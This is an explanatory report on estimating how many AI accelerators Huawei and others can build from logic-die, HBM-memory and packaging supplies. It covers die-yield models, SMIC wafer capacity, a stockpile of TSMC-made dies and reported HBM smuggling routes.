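# Estimating AI accelerator output from logic dies, memory stacks and packaging capacity

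## What goes into an accelerator, and why count it three ways?

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market. AMD sells rival chips, and Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres. The leading Chinese designer is Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones whose accelerators are called Ascend. The number of accelerators a company makes each year and the computing power of each determine how much computing capacity its customers can add for AI. Outsiders mostly have to estimate how many are made.

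Analysts can estimate accelerator output from the parts. Every accelerator contains one or more logic dies, which do the computing, and nearly every one contains several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data. A factory joins the two on an advanced-packaging line. Logic dies, HBM stacks and packaging are the three upstream supplies, or streams, and analysts can estimate each from different evidence, such as a foundry's revenue, a memory maker's exports or a packaging firm's expansion plans. If they know how much of one stream reached a company, they can work out how many accelerators it would make, then repeat the calculation for the other two.

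### From wafer to package

Logic dies are made on silicon wafers 300 mm across. A foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) prints the same circuit many times on each wafer, tests the copies and cuts them apart into individual dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, and on a large stockpile of dies it obtained from TSMC in breach of American export controls.

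A single die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to a comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's output by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI computing. Designers who want more silicon than that place two or more dies side by side. Large dies fail more often because one flaw can ruin a whole die, so the number of good dies per wafer depends heavily on die size.

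HBM and logic dies come from different factories. A memory maker takes dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and stacks eight or twelve of them vertically. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. The stacks have to sit right beside the logic die because thousands of fine wires connect them. Those wires run through the interposer, a thin layer, usually of silicon, beneath the dies and stacks. Mounting everything on the interposer is part of advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate".

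Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on the four American designers allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting the logic wafer, then about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. The memory has to be on hand when packaging starts. The logic, memory and packaging capacity for an accelerator that Nvidia sells in April have therefore usually been used in the first quarter, so comparing one quarter's sales with the same quarter's parts gives the wrong answer whenever output is growing.

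Here, one accelerator means one finished package, however many dies it holds. The word "chip" can mean either a die or a package, which can double a count. Nvidia announced a system as NVL144, counting dies, and in 2026 renamed it NVL72, counting packages. Before the renaming, the Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that a planned Huawei machine with 8,192 accelerators would have 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144. The ratio is about 114 if packages are counted in both machines.

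### Parts per package

| Accelerator | Logic dies | Area of each die | HBM stacks | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | about 665 mm² | 4 of 16 GB | 64 GB |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | about 665 mm² | 8 of 16 GB | 128 GB |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | about 400 mm² | 4 of 24 or 36 GB | 96 or 144 GB |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | about 400 mm² | probably no standard HBM | 128 GB |
| Nvidia B300 | 2 | close to 850 mm² | 8 of 36 GB | 288 GB |

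The 910C entry is the best supported of the Ascend rows. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei engineers, describes a package with two identical compute dies and eight memory stacks. It calls the chip only "Ascend 910", but *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) identifies the accelerators in the same 384-accelerator machine as 910Cs with two dies each. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms with Ascend hardware, gives 64 GB of memory for each of the two dies. Outside Huawei, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which also works out to about eight each.

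The evidence for the 910B is indirect. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* equates 2.9 million TSMC dies with 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which adds up only if each 910B has one die and each 910C has two. The 910B has 64 GB of memory, and the stacks that Chinese firms stockpiled held 16 GB each, which implies four stacks per 910B. The table uses the 910C's die area for the 910B because Patel and colleagues write that the TSMC dies fit either model.

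Counting pieces of silicon in a photograph would be a poor substitute for this sort of check, because some of the pieces do no computing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* lists eight pieces in the original Ascend 910: one compute die, a second die for moving data on and off the package, four memory stacks and two blank dies.

The 950DT has four memory stacks, according to Huawei documentation that Epoch AI cites. The stacks are probably eight dies high in the 96 GB version and twelve high in the 144 GB version, so an analyst needs to know which version Huawei is making to count memory in gigabytes, but not to count stacks. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, dates the start of the first computing cluster built on this new model to November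 2026.

Sources disagree about the 950PR's memory. Xu said that the chip uses the same die as the 950DT but has different memory, which he called a proprietary, low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the kind found in phones. It cites the low bandwidth, half the 910C's, and an unconfirmed photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM. The bandwidth figure is Huawei's own specification, and it fits Epoch's reading better than Huawei's label. If Epoch is right, each 950PR uses logic dies but no HBM, which is Huawei's scarcest part.

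Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell-generation accelerator, combines two logic dies of nearly the maximum size with eight memory stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists its memory as 288 GB, or 36 GB per stack.

### The smallest stream sets the limit

A company cannot finish more accelerators than its scarcest part allows. In symbols:

**Output ≤ y × min(D ÷ d, S ÷ s, P)**

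D is the number of good logic dies available and d the number in each package. S is the number of HBM stacks available and s the number in each package. P is the number of packages the line can start. The packaging yield, y, is the share of packages that work after assembly. It applies to all three terms because the dies and memory in a failed package are usually lost.

Suppose, with invented quantities, that a company making 910Cs has 2.4 million good dies, 8 million memory stacks and packaging capacity for 1.1 million starts. The dies are enough for 1.2 million packages and the stacks for 1 million. Memory runs out first, so it is the binding stream. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, the value Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the company finishes 800,000 accelerators and has 400,000 good dies left over. Ten percent more dies would not raise output, but ten percent more memory would add 80,000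 accelerators and fill the packaging line.

Analysts can easily leave out the packaging yield. The figure of 1.6 million 910Cs from 13 million stacks comes from dividing by eight, with no allowance for failed packages. At an 80 percent yield, the same memory makes 1.3 million. Analysts can also apply the yield twice, by discounting a reported count of packages that had already passed their final test. If the packager can recover some of the memory or dies from failed packages, the true limit is a little higher than the formula gives.

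When several models share a part, its supply limits their combined use of it. The 2.9 million TSMC dies could have gone into 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs, before packaging losses, so a total for "Ascends" means little without the mix of models. Both models need four memory stacks per logic die. The 950DT needs two per die, so a given number of stacks is enough for twice as many 950DTs as 910Cs, if the stacks are fast enough.

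Epoch AI uses the same relation in reverse, computing the parts used from estimated sales of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators. To get the number of logic wafers, for example, it divides the number of accelerators by the number whose dies fit on one wafer, then by die yield and packaging yield. If the result exceeded the world's supply, the sales estimate would have to be wrong.

### Capacity, throughput and upper bounds

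Each term in the formula should be throughput, the amount a line actually made, but published figures often give capacity, the amount it could make. Epoch AI has to use both. It calculates the number of wafers TSMC shipped, which is throughput, by dividing TSMC's reported revenue from each manufacturing process by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC does not disclose packaging figures, so for CoWoS Epoch uses outside estimates of how many wafers a month the lines can handle, which is capacity.

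The difference between packaging capacity and actual use matters more when the lines are less full. Epoch estimates that the four American designers took 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and the first of 2025, so capacity was then a good guide to how much packaging they used. Their share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Other customers may have used the remainder, or some of it may have stood idle. Assuming that the four filled the lines at the end of 2025 would overstate their use by almost a fifth.

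A second error comes from applying year-end capacity, the figure analysts tend to quote, to the whole year. The estimates behind Epoch's CoWoS series are 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it averaged about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025. Multiplying the December rate by twelve would overstate the year's total by 30 percent.

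The error is much larger for a line that is growing faster. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's wafer starts for HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats those figures as year-end rates and allows five months between the start of a memory wafer and the finished accelerator. Together, these choices cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by three quarters.

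Even with the right quantities, the formula gives only an upper bound. Turning that bound into an estimate takes further assumptions, mainly that the company used up its binding stream. That is plausible for Huawei, which acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not make enough to meet Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. The analyst also has to decide how much of a shared supply went to the company. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, whereas a strict upper bound would assign it all. Production can also differ from sales. Nvidia reportedly held around 700,000 finished H200s, an older model, at the end of 2025.

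The bound holds only for the supplies that the analyst has counted. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while the logic dies expected at the time would have been enough for more than 5 million. They assumed no smuggling and expected the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascends. Most of the difference comes from supplies that Patel and colleagues didn't count, since 750,000 of the Ascends are 950PRs with other memory and 430,000 are 910Cs built with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Their figure was a limit on 910Cs with Chinese memory, and would have been too low by a factor of five as a limit on all Ascends.

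### Who makes these counts

Export-control analysts want to know whether restrictions are working and which part to restrict next. Patel and colleagues use their count to argue that memory is the weak point in Huawei's supply and that Washington should guard it more closely. They put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 Ascends and dismiss a reported figure of 200,000. Their article openly argues for stricter controls, so its inputs are worth checking, but Epoch later found the same bottleneck.

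Forecasters use the counts to project how much computing power each country will have. Epoch AI concludes from its own counts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists some narrower uses for these estimates: finding which part is scarce, checking estimates of chip sales, and testing a condition in US policy on licences to export the H200 to China, under which those exports must not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to customers in the United States. Proposals for international agreements on AI compute need a more demanding estimate of one country's output, which another country can compare with the output the first has declared.

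## How many good logic dies does a factory turn out?

A company's yearly supply of good logic dies, D in the formula above, depends on how many wafers the foundry starts, what share of them it gives to accelerators, how many dies fit on each wafer and how many of those dies work. The company may also have dies in store from earlier years. In symbols:

**D = W × q × G × Y + B**

W is the number of wafers the foundry starts in the year, q the share that carries the company's accelerator dies, G the gross dies per wafer, Y the die yield and B the number of dies the company takes out of storage. The die area determines G to within a few percent. The other inputs are estimates, and published values for Huawei differ by a factor of two for both W and Y. Errors in the inputs compound because the calculation multiplies them together.

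### Gross dies per wafer

Dividing the area of the wafer by the area of the die gives too high a count, because rectangles can't fill a circle and a die that overlaps the edge is useless. A common approximation subtracts the partial dies:

**G = π(w ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πw ÷ √(2A)**

Here w is the usable diameter of the wafer and A is the area of the die. The outermost few millimetres rarely produce working circuits, so this example excludes a 3 mm ring at the edge, leaving a 300 mm wafer with a usable diameter of 294 mm. For the 910C's die of about 665 mm², the formula gives 102 minus 25, or 77 dies. For the Ascend 950's die of about 400 mm², it gives 170 minus 33, or 137. Subtracting the dies lost at the edge lowers the count by about a quarter for the larger die and a fifth for the smaller one.

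The formula ignores the exact shape of the die and the narrow lanes along which the saw cuts. Using the full 300 mm wafer diameter would give 80 and 143 dies. Choices like these change the estimate by about 5 percent, much less than the other inputs do.

### From flaws to yield

A speck of dust or a badly printed feature can ruin a die. The defect density, written δ here, is the average number of such chip-killing flaws per square centimetre of wafer. If flaws fall at random, the chance that a die escapes all of them is

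**Y = e^(−A × δ)**

with A now in square centimetres. This is the Poisson model. Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so if half the small dies on a process work, only a quarter of dies twice as large will.

An analyst can estimate a chip's yield from that of another chip made on the same process. Epoch AI starts from the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, and assumes that 70 percent of its dies work, which implies 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. An 800 mm² die has 5.8 times the area, so its expected yield is 0.7 to the power 5.8, or 12 percent. The same calculation gives 18 percent for the 910C's die and 35 percent for the 950's.

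Epoch's 70 percent is an illustration of how hard it is to stack large dies, not a measurement. The larger the die is relative to the phone chip, the more an error in that figure matters. If 60 percent of the phone chips work, the yield at 665 mm² is 8 percent, and if 80 percent work, it is 34 percent. So an error of ten points in the phone chip's yield roughly halves or doubles the number of working large dies.

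The Poisson model also tends to be too pessimistic about large dies, because real flaws cluster. Five flaws that land close together may ruin one die, while five scattered flaws may ruin five. For this reason *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers the negative-binomial model:

**Y = (1 + Aδ ÷ α)^(−α)**

The clustering parameter α is small when flaws cluster strongly. As α grows, the formula approaches the Poisson one. The Murphy model reaches a similar result by assuming that the defect density itself varies around its average:

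**Y = ((1 − e^(−Aδ)) ÷ (Aδ))²**

All three models in the table are fitted to Epoch's assumed yield for the phone chip, then extrapolated to larger dies. α is set to 10, the example value that *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) gives for 7 nm chips.

| Die area | Gross dies per wafer | Poisson | Negative binomial | Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 440 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
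| 400 mm² | 137 | 35% | 37% | 38% |
| 665 mm² | 77 | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| 800 mm² | 62 | 12% | 15% | 17% |

With stronger defect clustering (α = 3), the yield at 665 mm² rises to 24 percent. The choice of yield model can therefore raise the estimated count of good large dies by about a third, but it matters less than the 70 percent input yield.

Other authors assume far fewer flaws. The example in *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* uses 0.09 flaws per square centimetre with its α of 10, and Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, use 0.1 with the Murphy model for a chip resembling AMD's MI300X. Under either assumption, more than half of 665 mm² dies would work. Epoch's example implies almost three times as many flaws, which is believable for SMIC. Patel and colleagues attribute SMIC's poor yields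 to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making dies this large.

The phone chip may also be an imperfect guide because some flaws are harmless. Watson and colleagues multiply the area of each part by a critical-area fraction, the proportion in which a flaw does damage. They set it at 100 percent for logic dies and 15 percent for the interposer, which carries only wiring. If flaws are harmless in a larger share of an accelerator die than of a phone chip, the accelerator's yield will be better than the table suggests. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) handles such uncertainty sensibly by giving each process a range of defect densities and a range of clustering parameters, then calculating the number of working dies from them.

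### Why Huawei may have chosen smaller dies

By the Poisson figures, a wafer yields about 14 good dies of the 910C's size or 48 of the 950's. At two dies per accelerator, that is enough for nearly seven 910Cs or 24 Ascend 950s, before packaging losses. The 950 count is higher partly because each package contains less silicon, but the wafer with smaller dies also yields more working silicon, about 19,000 mm² compared with 9,000 mm².

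Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason for the change. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC, where large dies are costly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, notes that Huawei's roadmap showed a 2026 chip less powerful than its best chip at the time. CFR sees this as a possible sign that Chinese foundries were struggling to make powerful AI chips in quantity.

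In both arguments, the evidence for a yield problem is a design decision that has another possible explanation. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, its densest process in mass production. A denser process fits the same circuits into less area, which may account for some of the shrinkage. New processes also tend to start with more defects than established ones, so a 35 percent yield may be too high for the first 950 dies.

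### Switching off faulty cores

An accelerator die repeats the same computing core many times, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the die as a slower version. This practice, called binning, can change the count of usable dies more than the choice of yield model does.

Suppose the cores take up 60 percent of a 665 mm² die and the manufacturer accepts one faulty core. At Epoch's implied defect density, the average die has 1.73 flaws. About 18 percent of dies have no flaws, and 31 percent have exactly one. In 60 percent of those single-flaw dies, or 18 percent of all dies, the flaw lies in a core. The usable share is therefore 36 percent, twice the share of flawless dies. If the manufacturer accepts two faulty cores, the usable share rises to 46 percent. For a 400 mm² die, accepting one faulty core raises the yield from 35 to 57 percent, a proportionally smaller gain because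 fewer of the smaller dies have a flaw.

Binning gives the manufacturer more accelerators with less computing power in each. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* therefore tracks the average number of working cores per chip as well as the yield. An analyst needs the higher yield from binning to count packages, and also needs to know how many cores are enabled to convert them to H100-equivalents. Some designers switch off the same number of cores on every die so that all units perform alike, so even perfect dies run below full capability.

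Journalists and think tanks have reported yields for Huawei's Ascend dies without defining yield. A yield that includes partly faulty dies can be twice as high as one that excludes them.

### What yield does SMIC get?

Asia Financial's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite* (2024) put the yield of Huawei's SMIC-made Ascend chips at about 20 percent. In February 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40 percent. According to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, the newspaper also reported that the Ascend line was profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for a 60 percent yield. TechPowerUp (2025) adds that the yield had doubled from 20 percent within a year. But a month after the *Financial Times* article, the Center for Strategic and International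 Studies, a Washington think tank, still put SMIC's yield at roughly 20 percent in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

Converting these numbers to defect densities is one way to compare them. If only perfect dies count, a 20 percent yield at 665 mm² means 0.24 defects per square centimetre, 40 percent means 0.14 and 60 percent means 0.08. Huawei's 60 percent target would then require a lower defect density than the 0.09 and 0.1 that researchers assume for established processes. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays the *Financial Times*' description of 60 percent as the industry standard for similar chips, which makes it more likely that Huawei's target includes partly faulty dies.

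If dies with one faulty core also count, as in the example above, a 40 percent yield corresponds to 0.24 flaws per square centimetre, the same density that gives a 20 percent yield of perfect dies. The CSIS and *Financial Times* figures could therefore describe the same production line. This density is also close to the 0.26 in Epoch's phone-chip example. Even so, the doubling over a year would have to come from a cleaner process or from a decision to sell more of the faulty dies.

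It is also unclear whether the reported 910C yields refer to dies or to finished packages. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. If the 40 percent figure already included those losses, the die yield would be 53 percent. A wafer would then give 41 good dies, compared with 31 at a die yield of 40 percent and 15 at 20 percent.

Patel and colleagues base their forecast on yields lower than those of TSMC and Intel. They call these yields conservative and expect SMIC to exceed them. They also argue that Chinese logic output is large and that memory is the bottleneck, and assuming a low yield works against that argument. This makes their conclusion about logic somewhat more trustworthy, although the yield is still an estimate.

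### How many wafers can SMIC start?

Claims about SMIC's advanced capacity look further apart than they are because they cover different groups of processes. The most recent claims come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

| Source | Wafers a month | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 20,000 | 7 nm production |
| CSIS, from industry sources in December 2024 | 85,000 | What SMIC's lithography machines could support at 14, 7 and 5 nm |
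| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at end-2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | 7 nm and below |
| Tom's Hardware, 2026 | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | 22 nm and below |
| Tom's Hardware, 2026 | 100,000 | SMIC's goal for 7 and 5 nm |

The 85,000 is a ceiling because CSIS found that SMIC had enough lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, but was short of American tools for other steps, such as etching and depositing material. Tom's Hardware's range for 2025 covers every process from 22 nm down, and the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate for 7 nm would take up nearly all of it. They call their estimate conservative, but it is at the high end of what others report.

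Tom's Hardware describes the goal of 100,000 as a fivefold increase over two years, so the starting point was 20,000, the same as CSIS's figure. The estimates are consistent if SMIC more than doubled its 7 nm capacity during 2025. If the expansion ran late, an estimate based on 45,000 would overstate the wafers available at the end of that year by up to a factor of two.

SMIC's accounts don't settle the question. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*, a Reuters report from August 2026, gives a total monthly capacity of 1.1 million "8-inch equivalents", a unit that counts each 300 mm wafer as 2.25 smaller ones. That is about 490,000 wafers of 300 mm across all processes, of which 60,000 advanced wafers would be about an eighth. SMIC added 8,000 wafers of monthly 300 mm capacity in the second quarter, or 32,000 a year at that rate. The rise of 15,000 in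 advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expect for 2026 would be nearly half of that, which is possible for a company under pressure to make more AI chips.

SMIC's rising revenue doesn't show how much its 7 nm lines produce, because the company, unlike TSMC, doesn't break its revenue down by process. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that the second-quarter surge came mainly from AI-related chips other than CPUs and GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* lists power-management chips and parts for optical transceivers among them. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion the following quarter, and *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, again attributes the growth to chips such as controllers and specialty memory. The 93.7 percent utilisation that SMIC reported for the second quarter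 is also a company-wide average, so it may not hold for the 7 nm lines.

JP Morgan analysts cited by Tom's Hardware estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from wafer start to packaged accelerator, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. Accelerators finished during 2026 would therefore come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. The relevant capacity for 2026 output is thus closer to the end-2025 figure of 45,000 than to the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues give for 2026.

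Counting SMIC alone could also miss wafers. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei is building its own factories, which some reports suggest could together outproduce SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware mentions two dedicated plants with unclear ownership. But according to The Standard, SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm logic in August 2026, so these factories have probably added little to Huawei's output so far.

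### What share goes to Ascend?

SMIC's 7 nm lines also make phone processors and other companies' AI chips. Outsiders can't see how SMIC divides its wafers among them, so it is better to treat Huawei's accelerator share as one uncertain input than to build it up from guesses about each customer.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that Ascend dies took a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity, because at SMIC's yields small phone chips made better business sense. They thought the share could rise quickly. Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still buy processors made at TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer phone chips without causing a shortage in China. They also believe that Huawei has had data-centre processors and networking chips made at TSMC, which frees more of SMIC's capacity.

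Competition for SMIC's lines has increased since then. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than chip design. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese accelerator designer, both depend on SMIC. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei's size and influence with the Chinese government give it the most leverage over SMIC, which puts it in a better position than its rivals to get wafers.

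One way to check an output forecast is to calculate the share of SMIC's capacity it would require. Epoch's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At Epoch's assumed packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei needs 2.7 million good dies to make them. At a die yield of 35 percent, or 48 good dies per wafer, that takes about 55,000 wafers over the year, or 4,600 a month. This is a tenth of SMIC's capacity if it is 45,000 wafers a month and just under a quarter if it is 20,000. At a die yield of 12 percent, the shares would be 31 and 69 percent. The required share is implausibly large only if SMIC's capacity and yield are both near the bottom of their ranges.

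The same arithmetic can reveal mistakes in published estimates. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies per month. A wafer holds only 77 dies of 665 mm², so 20,000 wafers hold 1.5 million, including defective ones. They presumably meant millions per year, since 20,000 wafers a month would give 7.4 million good dies a year at a yield of 40 percent. Their claim that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity could produce more than a million dies does hold up over a year. Five percent of 60,000 wafers a month gives 1.1 million good dies a year at a yield of 40 percent, though only half a million at 18 percent.

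### The dies from TSMC

An exact count of SMIC's wafers would still have given the wrong figure for Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025, because many of the dies came from Taiwan.

American sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In 2024 Huawei evaded them by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. TSMC and TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, uncovered the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TSMC stopped the shipments and opened an internal investigation. In January 2025 the US government introduced the Foundry Rule, which restricts advanced chip production to approved designers. CSIS expected the rule to close the route Huawei had used.

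Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, gives more than 3 million for Chinese firms' AI efforts as a whole.

Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In early 2025 TrendForce had relayed reports that the 910C was a fully in-house chip made by SMIC, but the teardown shows that this was wrong for at least some units. A teardown covers only the samples opened, so it can prove that Huawei used TSMC dies but can't show what proportion of the dies came from TSMC.

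Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. The 2025 shipments contain 1.46 million dies, and the 2024 shipments contain at most 0.76 million, even if nearly half of the units were 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, the two years together used at most 2.8 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million from TSMC. Huawei could therefore have built every one of those accelerators without a working die from SMIC, so SMIC's contribution can't be worked out from shipments alone. If the TSMC stock had been 2 million dies, SMIC would have had to supply between 450,000 and 770,000.

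Patel and colleagues count some SMIC dies in those shipments, but how many can't be determined from the shipments alone. An analyst therefore can't infer SMIC's yield or wafer starts from Ascend sales in 2024 and 2025. Estimating sales from wafers would also have failed, because it would have left out the dies Huawei took from the stock.

Yield also makes the size of the stock uncertain. Epoch describes a purchase of wafers, while the other sources count dies. Patel and colleagues treat all 2.9 million dies as usable. If that figure instead included defective dies, a yield of 55 percent would leave only 1.6 million good ones.

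In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the rest of its foreign components during 2026. Making the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch forecasts for that year would take another 1.1 million dies. That would bring Huawei's total use over the three years to between 3.5 and 3.8 million, so SMIC would have had to make at least 600,000 of the 910-size dies. A line starting 20,000 wafers a month could make that many in about a month at a yield of 40 percent, or in a little over two months at 18 percent.

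SMIC's dies can go into storage as well. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for. The leftover dies could be packaged later, when more memory arrives, which would raise Huawei's output without any increase in wafer starts.

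## How many accelerators can the memory supply support?

Huawei has recently been limited more by HBM than by wafers, because it has logic dies to spare. Chinese firms bought a large stock of foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and more have reached China since then through smuggling and loopholes. Two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, are also trying to make their own. In the output formula, S is the total number of stacks Huawei gets from these sources.

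### The stock bought before the controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. Samsung had failed to sell much of its HBM to Western accelerator makers and used the delay to sell it to China instead. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the last month before the deadline, and that other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million. Samsung told the hardware news site Wccftech that it strictly complies with US export rules, which is compatible with the estimate because the December sales came before enforcement began.

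Epoch AI uses the 13 million to work out how much foreign memory Huawei had left for 2026. It assumes that 80 percent of the stacks went to Huawei, that each holds 16 GB and that 80 percent of packages survive assembly. The subtraction runs as follows:

1. Huawei receives 80 percent of 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It builds 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025, with four stacks in each. Allowing for failed packages, they use 1.5 million stacks.
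3. It builds 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks in each, which use 6.1 million.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough to start 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 work.

Huawei's share of the memory stock is enough for 1.04 million working 910Cs. Huawei has already built the equivalent of 760,000, counting each 910B as half a 910C because it uses half as much memory. That leaves enough for about 280,000 more, but a modest error in either of the first two figures would change this remainder a great deal.

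| Assumption changed | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 280,000 |
| Huawei's share is 70% or 90% | 150,000 or 410,000 |
| Packaging yield is 70% or 90% | 150,000 or 410,000 |
| Both are 70% or both are 90% | 36,000 or 556,000 |
| The stock was 10 million stacks | 40,000 |
| Huawei received the whole stock | 540,000 |

The last two rows are plausible. Epoch AI describes the stock as "more than 10 million" stacks in one place and roughly 13 million in another. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled the 13 million stacks, but wrote in September that China had.

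It is also unclear whether the 13 million stacks are what Chinese firms held at the end of 2024 or everything they had ever received. Epoch AI assumes the stacks were built up in the last few months of that year, so it subtracts only the accelerators made from late 2024 onwards. But if 7 million of Samsung's stacks arrived in December, the other 4.4 million arrived earlier, and some of them may have gone into the Ascends that Huawei shipped in 2024. Subtracting all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 would leave enough memory for fewer than 60,000 910Cs, even if every 2024 unit was a 910B. That would fit their expectation that the foreign supply would run out by the end of 2025.

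The type of memory matters as well as the amount. Epoch AI says the stock is mostly HBM2E, an older generation, in 16 GB stacks. The smaller version of the 950DT needs 24 GB stacks and faster memory, so Huawei can't use the old stacks in its new accelerator. Epoch therefore assigns all of them to the 910C. Adding the stock to newer memory and dividing by the 950DT's requirement would overstate how many 950DTs Huawei could build.

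### Smuggled stacks

American export controls apply to HBM sold by itself, but a packaged chip that contains HBM can still go to China if its computing power is below a set limit. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that HBM2E was reaching China through this exception. CoAsia Electronics, the sole distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, sold the memory to Faraday, a company that designs chips for others. Faraday had a packaging firm, SPIL, mount it beside a cheap logic die and then shipped the package to China. SemiAnalysis thinks the solder was deliberately weak, so that buyers could easily remove the memory and put it in their own accelerators.

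The main evidence on quantity is financial. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in 2025, just after the controls began. CoAsia and Faraday both publish monthly revenue, which Epoch AI compares with an earlier baseline. It treats the excess as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB and attributes 80 percent of the result to Huawei. For 2025, this is enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs, and for 2026, it is enough for 80,000 950DTs with 96 GB each.

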